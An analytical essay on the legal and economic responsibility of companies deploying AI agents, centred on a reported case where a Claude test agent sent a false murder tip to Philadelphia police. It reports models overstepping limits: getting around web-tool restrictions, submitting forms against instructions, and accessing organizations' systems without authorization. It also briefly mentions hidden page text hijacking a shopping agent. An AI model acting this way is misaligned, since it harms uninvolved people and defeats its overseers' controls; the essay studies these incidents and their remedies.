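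The spam filter kept the tip from the department's Real-Time Crime Center, which would have reviewed it. The filter alerted nobody, and the e-mail was still in the spam folder when the police looked for it in October. Officials haven't explained why the filter flagged it. If it did so because of the missing name or the vague wording, it could just as easily hide a message from a frightened witness. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* quotes the department's view that any tip is "a lead to assess", so a detective would probably have checked this one before acting on it.

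### Instructions that didn't stop the agent

The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models also ran commands on a university's server, submitted forms on government websites, reached data that normally requires payment, and got around limits on their own web tools. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Many cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

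Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of the results, but they depended partly on other people's safeguards. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a test model sent the State Department 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

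In the Philadelphia test, Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Like the limit of 1,000 boxes, the instructions covered only what someone had thought to prohibit.

A better instruction might not have been enough. In another test, Anthropic told the same model to fill in forms but stop before submitting them. The model submitted several because it expected one more confirmation page. An instruction works only if the model follows it and understands the page correctly, while software that blocks submissions to outside websites doesn't depend on the model's understanding.

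### What each side could have noticed

Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs four hours to add such a block to a test that visits 10,000 websites. The block costs $400. If each website instead spent $10 to keep the agent out, together they would spend $100,000. Many other sites would also have to spend $10 each, because no site knows whether the test will choose it. The deployer is therefore the least-cost avoider.

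The police could have learned little from the tip itself. A careful reader might have noticed that it referred to a description that wasn't on the page, but a real witness could have heard a description elsewhere. A test to keep out software would also deter some people. If it deterred one witness in 50, a site that receives 500 genuine tips a year would lose ten. For unsolved murders, losing those tips could easily be worse than reading a few false ones.

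Even organizations with more at stake may miss an agent's actions. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The two organizations Anthropic could reach had not detected the access themselves, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Anthropic, by contrast, had a transcript of everything its agent did, but there were too many for people to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for break-ins across about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending a minute on each would have needed more than 150,000 hours. An earlier, narrower search had missed an incident from January. ITmedia reports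 that the company's review started with cybersecurity tests in July and only later reached tests that use real websites, which may explain why the tip took so long to surface.

A narrower daily check would have been much easier. Anthropic could have used software to list every form an agent had submitted to an outside website the previous day, and had someone read the list. The tip would probably have stood out on July 19, because the test gave the model no reason to contact the police.

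### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic ended the test that produced the tip and added a validation step for future ones. It also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behavior. It dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline, and restricted Claude's web tools. It is fixing or removing training environments that encourage the model to get around restrictions.

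New software detects and blocks these behaviors in most of Anthropic's evaluations and internal use of agents. When Anthropic tested it on the reported cases, it blocked every one. Merrill Lynch could have tested its trading limits the same way. But Anthropic's test shows only that the software stops mistakes the company already knows about, so the internet cutoff is more reassuring for now.

Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic announced no changes to web access in its customer products. A customer's agent can also submit a false form, and Anthropic's internal cutoff doesn't prevent that.

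On the day of the report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI, announced that AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents and fix the problems. Aydogan reports that the statement included no penalties for companies that don't comply. A duty to notify still helps website owners, who may have no other way to find out about an incident, but it can't help while the deployer is itself unaware, as Anthropic was for 72 days.

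### Negligence and small harms to strangers

A website owner who has no contract with the deployer can sue it for negligence. To succeed, the owner must show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

Carelessness might be fairly easy to prove against a company that lets an agent use random websites without blocking submissions. Recovering money for the harm would be harder, because American courts rarely compensate strangers for purely financial losses such as wasted working time, and many don't let a city recover the ordinary cost of sending its police. If a false tip had led officers to injure someone at the wrong address, that person would have a stronger claim, though the deployer would blame the police for acting on an anonymous message.

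Trespass law isn't much help either. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a former employee who sent unwanted e-mails to thousands of Intel's staff hadn't trespassed on its computers, because the e-mails neither damaged the computers nor impaired their operation. A single tip in a spam folder wouldn't be a trespass under that test.

These rules make sense for isolated nuisances, but they give deployers little reason to prevent many small harms. An agent that wastes $20 worth of time at each of 10,000 websites causes $200,000 of harm, and none of the owners would sue over $20. The customers who lost a cent a share to poor order routing had the same problem, but at least a regulator examined their brokers.

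### What California's AB 316 adds

California's AB 316 removes only the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A company can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, and the person suing still has to prove negligence or another ground for liability.

Under AB 316, Anthropic couldn't defend itself in a case like Philadelphia's by arguing that Claude decided to send the tip. It could argue that nobody would have expected a test of example tasks to produce a false murder tip. That argument seems weak, since many web pages have forms and the instructions left the model free to submit them. A Pennsylvania court could also decide to apply its own state's law instead of AB 316.

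The statute's effect is less clear when several companies' agents are involved. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes one company's agent passing a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third. No person chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part. Srinivasan argues that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defense. All three seem to lose it under the statute's wording, since each developed or used an AI system. Proving what each contributed is harder, because most multi-agent systems keep no record of what one agent told another. Srinivasan would require a log of every handoff, a verifiable identity for each agent and explicit rules for dividing liability. The first two would also help website owners find out whom to contact.

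### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to imposing a direct duty to monitor. Under article 26, a deployer of a high-risk AI system must monitor its operation based on the provider's instructions for use. The deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and retain any logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for systems the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or education, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products.

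Many agents will never be high-risk, because their uses aren't on the list. Under article 26, a European police force that used AI to judge the reliability of evidence might have to monitor that system, but a company whose general-purpose agent sent the force a false tip probably wouldn't have to monitor the agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the deployer's duty amounts to passive observation, which suits agents poorly because they are meant to work largely without people. The legal text only partly supports this. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and it must report a serious incident immediately. The person in charge of oversight must have the authority to act, and a separate article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can intervene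 or stop them.

The criticism is stronger for the period before anyone discovers a problem. Article 26 sets no interval for checking and doesn't expressly require the deployer to limit the agent's actions. Much depends on the provider's instructions. A deployer that read its agent's logs every two months might satisfy article 26 if the instructions required nothing more. The European trading rules, by contrast, require a firm to monitor its algorithms live and have alerts within five seconds.

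The duty also fits strangers poorly because Article 26 requires the deployer to inform the provider, the authorities and sometimes the distributor or importer, but not the owner of the website where the agent did the damage. A false tip in a spam folder probably isn't a "serious incident" anyway, since the Act limits that term to harms such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights law.

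### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in AI agent. A customer logged in to Amazon can ask the agent to find a product and buy it through their own account. Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop this, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits access to a computer without authorization, and on a similar California statute.

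Perplexity mainly argues that the customer's permission is enough. It says customers may shop in their own accounts, and the agent does only what they ask. The agent works in a browser on the customer's device, which makes it look like the customer's tool rather than a company entering Amazon's computers. Amazon answers that it owns the computers, that its terms restrict automated tools, and that customers can't grant permission it has refused.

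Amazon has a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Facebook users had let a company called Power use their accounts, but Facebook had told Power to stop. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw the visitor out despite the friend's permission. Perplexity can reply that its agent only makes purchases that its customers are entitled to make, while Power also sent promotional messages to users' friends.

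The companies also disagree about whether the agent must identify itself. Amazon complained that Comet's agent looked like a person using Chrome. It wants agents to operate openly so that it can protect customers' data and decide which ones to allow. Perplexity argues that an agent acting for a customer deserves the same treatment as the customer, and that Amazon wants to keep people looking at its advertisements.

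In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found that Amazon was likely to win because the agent entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She also accepted that Amazon had lost more than the $5,000 the federal statute requires, partly through the time employees spent on tools to block the agent. Later that month the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold. Neither ruling finally decided whether a customer's permission is enough.

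Under Judge Chesney's reasoning, a platform can bar an agent by objecting to it. That power is of little use if the platform can't tell the agent from a customer, which is why identification matters so much to both companies.

### Why a website needs to recognize an agent

An agent in a customer's browser uses the customer's login, device and internet connection, so its activity may look normal to the website's operator. The operator can look for signs such as very fast clicking, but some people click fast and an agent can slow down.

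Unless agents' orders are labeled, a seller can't focus its checks on the orders most likely to be wrong. Suppose the box supplier receives 1,000 orders a day, 20 of them from agents. One in 20 agent orders is wrong, compared with one in 1,000 human orders. If agents identify themselves, the supplier can check just their 20 orders for about $6.67 and expect to find one mistake. If they don't, it has to check all 1,000 for about $333 to find about two, or roughly $168 per mistake.

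A label would have been just as useful in Philadelphia. If the form had been marked as an automated test by Anthropic, the police site could have rejected it automatically, or someone could have called the company in July. An agent can copy a plain text label, so a reliable label would need a digital signature that the website can verify. It would also need to include a contact who can stop the agent, because knowing only that a visitor is software doesn't help much in reporting a fault.

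Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. It doesn't clearly require an agent to identify itself as AI to another company's website.

### How identification could shut out rivals

The same label that lets a shop check an agent's orders also lets it reject them all. Amazon has commercial reasons to reject them. It sells advertising, which an agent may ignore, and it has its own shopping assistant and Buy for Me, an agent that buys from other shops' websites for Amazon's customers. Amazon could welcome agents in principle while admitting only its own and those of companies that pay.

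Amazon's security concerns may still be genuine. An agent with access to a shopping account can see addresses and past orders, and hidden text on a web page might cause it to buy something the customer doesn't want. A court would find it hard to separate these reasons from the commercial ones, because the same technical block serves both.

Revealing less in the label could limit the problem. An independent registry could confirm that a visitor is an agent, that it meets certain standards and that its operator can be contacted, without naming the operator unless something goes wrong. A shop could then query large orders from all agents but would have more trouble singling out a rival's agent. The shop might still recognize a popular agent by its behavior, and it could still refuse all agents.

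### Certified delegation

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose to limit that refusal. They ask who should decide whether an agent may do what an account holder may already do by hand. Their "delegation right" would let the account holder authorize an agent within the account's existing permissions and withdraw that authority at any time. It would give the agent's provider no independent right to enter the platform, and it wouldn't cover scraping or getting past security controls.

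The duties under their proposal fall roughly as follows:

| Party | What it has to do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Stay within the user's authorization, respect rate limits, take no more data than necessary, keep the agent secure and make its actions auditable | Protected access while the agent meets the standard |
| Platform | Admit certified agents and not refuse them merely because they are automated | The right to exclude agents that are uncertified or break the rules |
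| Account holder | Authorize the agent explicitly and define what it may do | The choice between acting by hand and using an agent, and the power to end the agent's access |

The economic argument is that a platform's veto can discourage people from spending money on an agent, because the platform can claim a share of the value after they have spent it. Suppose a user and an agent provider must together spend $80 to make an agent work well on a platform, and it then produces $100 of value. If the platform can veto the agent, nothing is produced unless all three parties take part. Zhang and Xu divide the value using the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join. Each would get $33.33, so the user and the provider would together receive $66.67. They can foresee that this won't cover the $80, so they don't spend it.

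Now suppose the user has a right to the agent, and the user and provider could produce $70 of value without the platform's cooperation. The platform adds $30 if it joins last, which happens in one-third of the possible orders, and otherwise adds nothing, so its share falls to $10. The user and provider together get $90, and the investment is worthwhile.

But the agent may also harm other customers. Suppose it causes $15 of harm that the provider could prevent for $6. If the provider doesn't bear the harm, it has no financial reason to prevent it. Certification makes the $6 a condition of access:

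| Who controls access | Do the user and provider invest? | Cost of harm or prevention | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | No | $0 | $0 |
| User | Yes | $15 of harm | $5 |
| Certified delegation | Yes | $6 of prevention | $14 |

A platform veto would be better than either alternative if the agent caused $40 of harm that no certificate could prevent. Zhang and Xu accept that platform control may be preferable where privacy or risks to third parties matter most, as they might on a social network that holds other people's messages. They present their simulations as illustrations, not estimates for any real dispute.

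Certification would settle part of the argument between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity's agent would have to meet the standard and show its authorization, and Amazon could no longer refuse it just for being software. But much would depend on who wrote the standard. Amazon could press for rate limits so low that agents became useless, while agent companies could press for security tests that almost any agent would pass. Certification could also protect large agent companies from small ones, because a $500,000 test would be a small expense for Google but a serious one for a startup.

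A certificate describes an agent as it was when it was tested. Its provider may replace the underlying model a month later, so certification would have to include retesting after significant changes. Even a current certificate can't show that a particular purchase is right. Ben's shopping agent could be secure, auditable and properly authorized and still buy three pairs of shoes. The platform would need a record to compare with the order, such as a signed payment mandate, and the account holder would still have to review the purchase.

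The proposal also doesn't help websites without accounts. Anyone may send a tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, so there was no account holder to authorize Claude or withdraw its access, and the police could hardly demand a certificate from visitors they couldn't recognize. The simplest rule for such sites would require deployers to block their agents from submitting forms to strangers unless a user has asked for that submission or the site has agreed to receive it. Anthropic could have followed that rule in July without the police's help.
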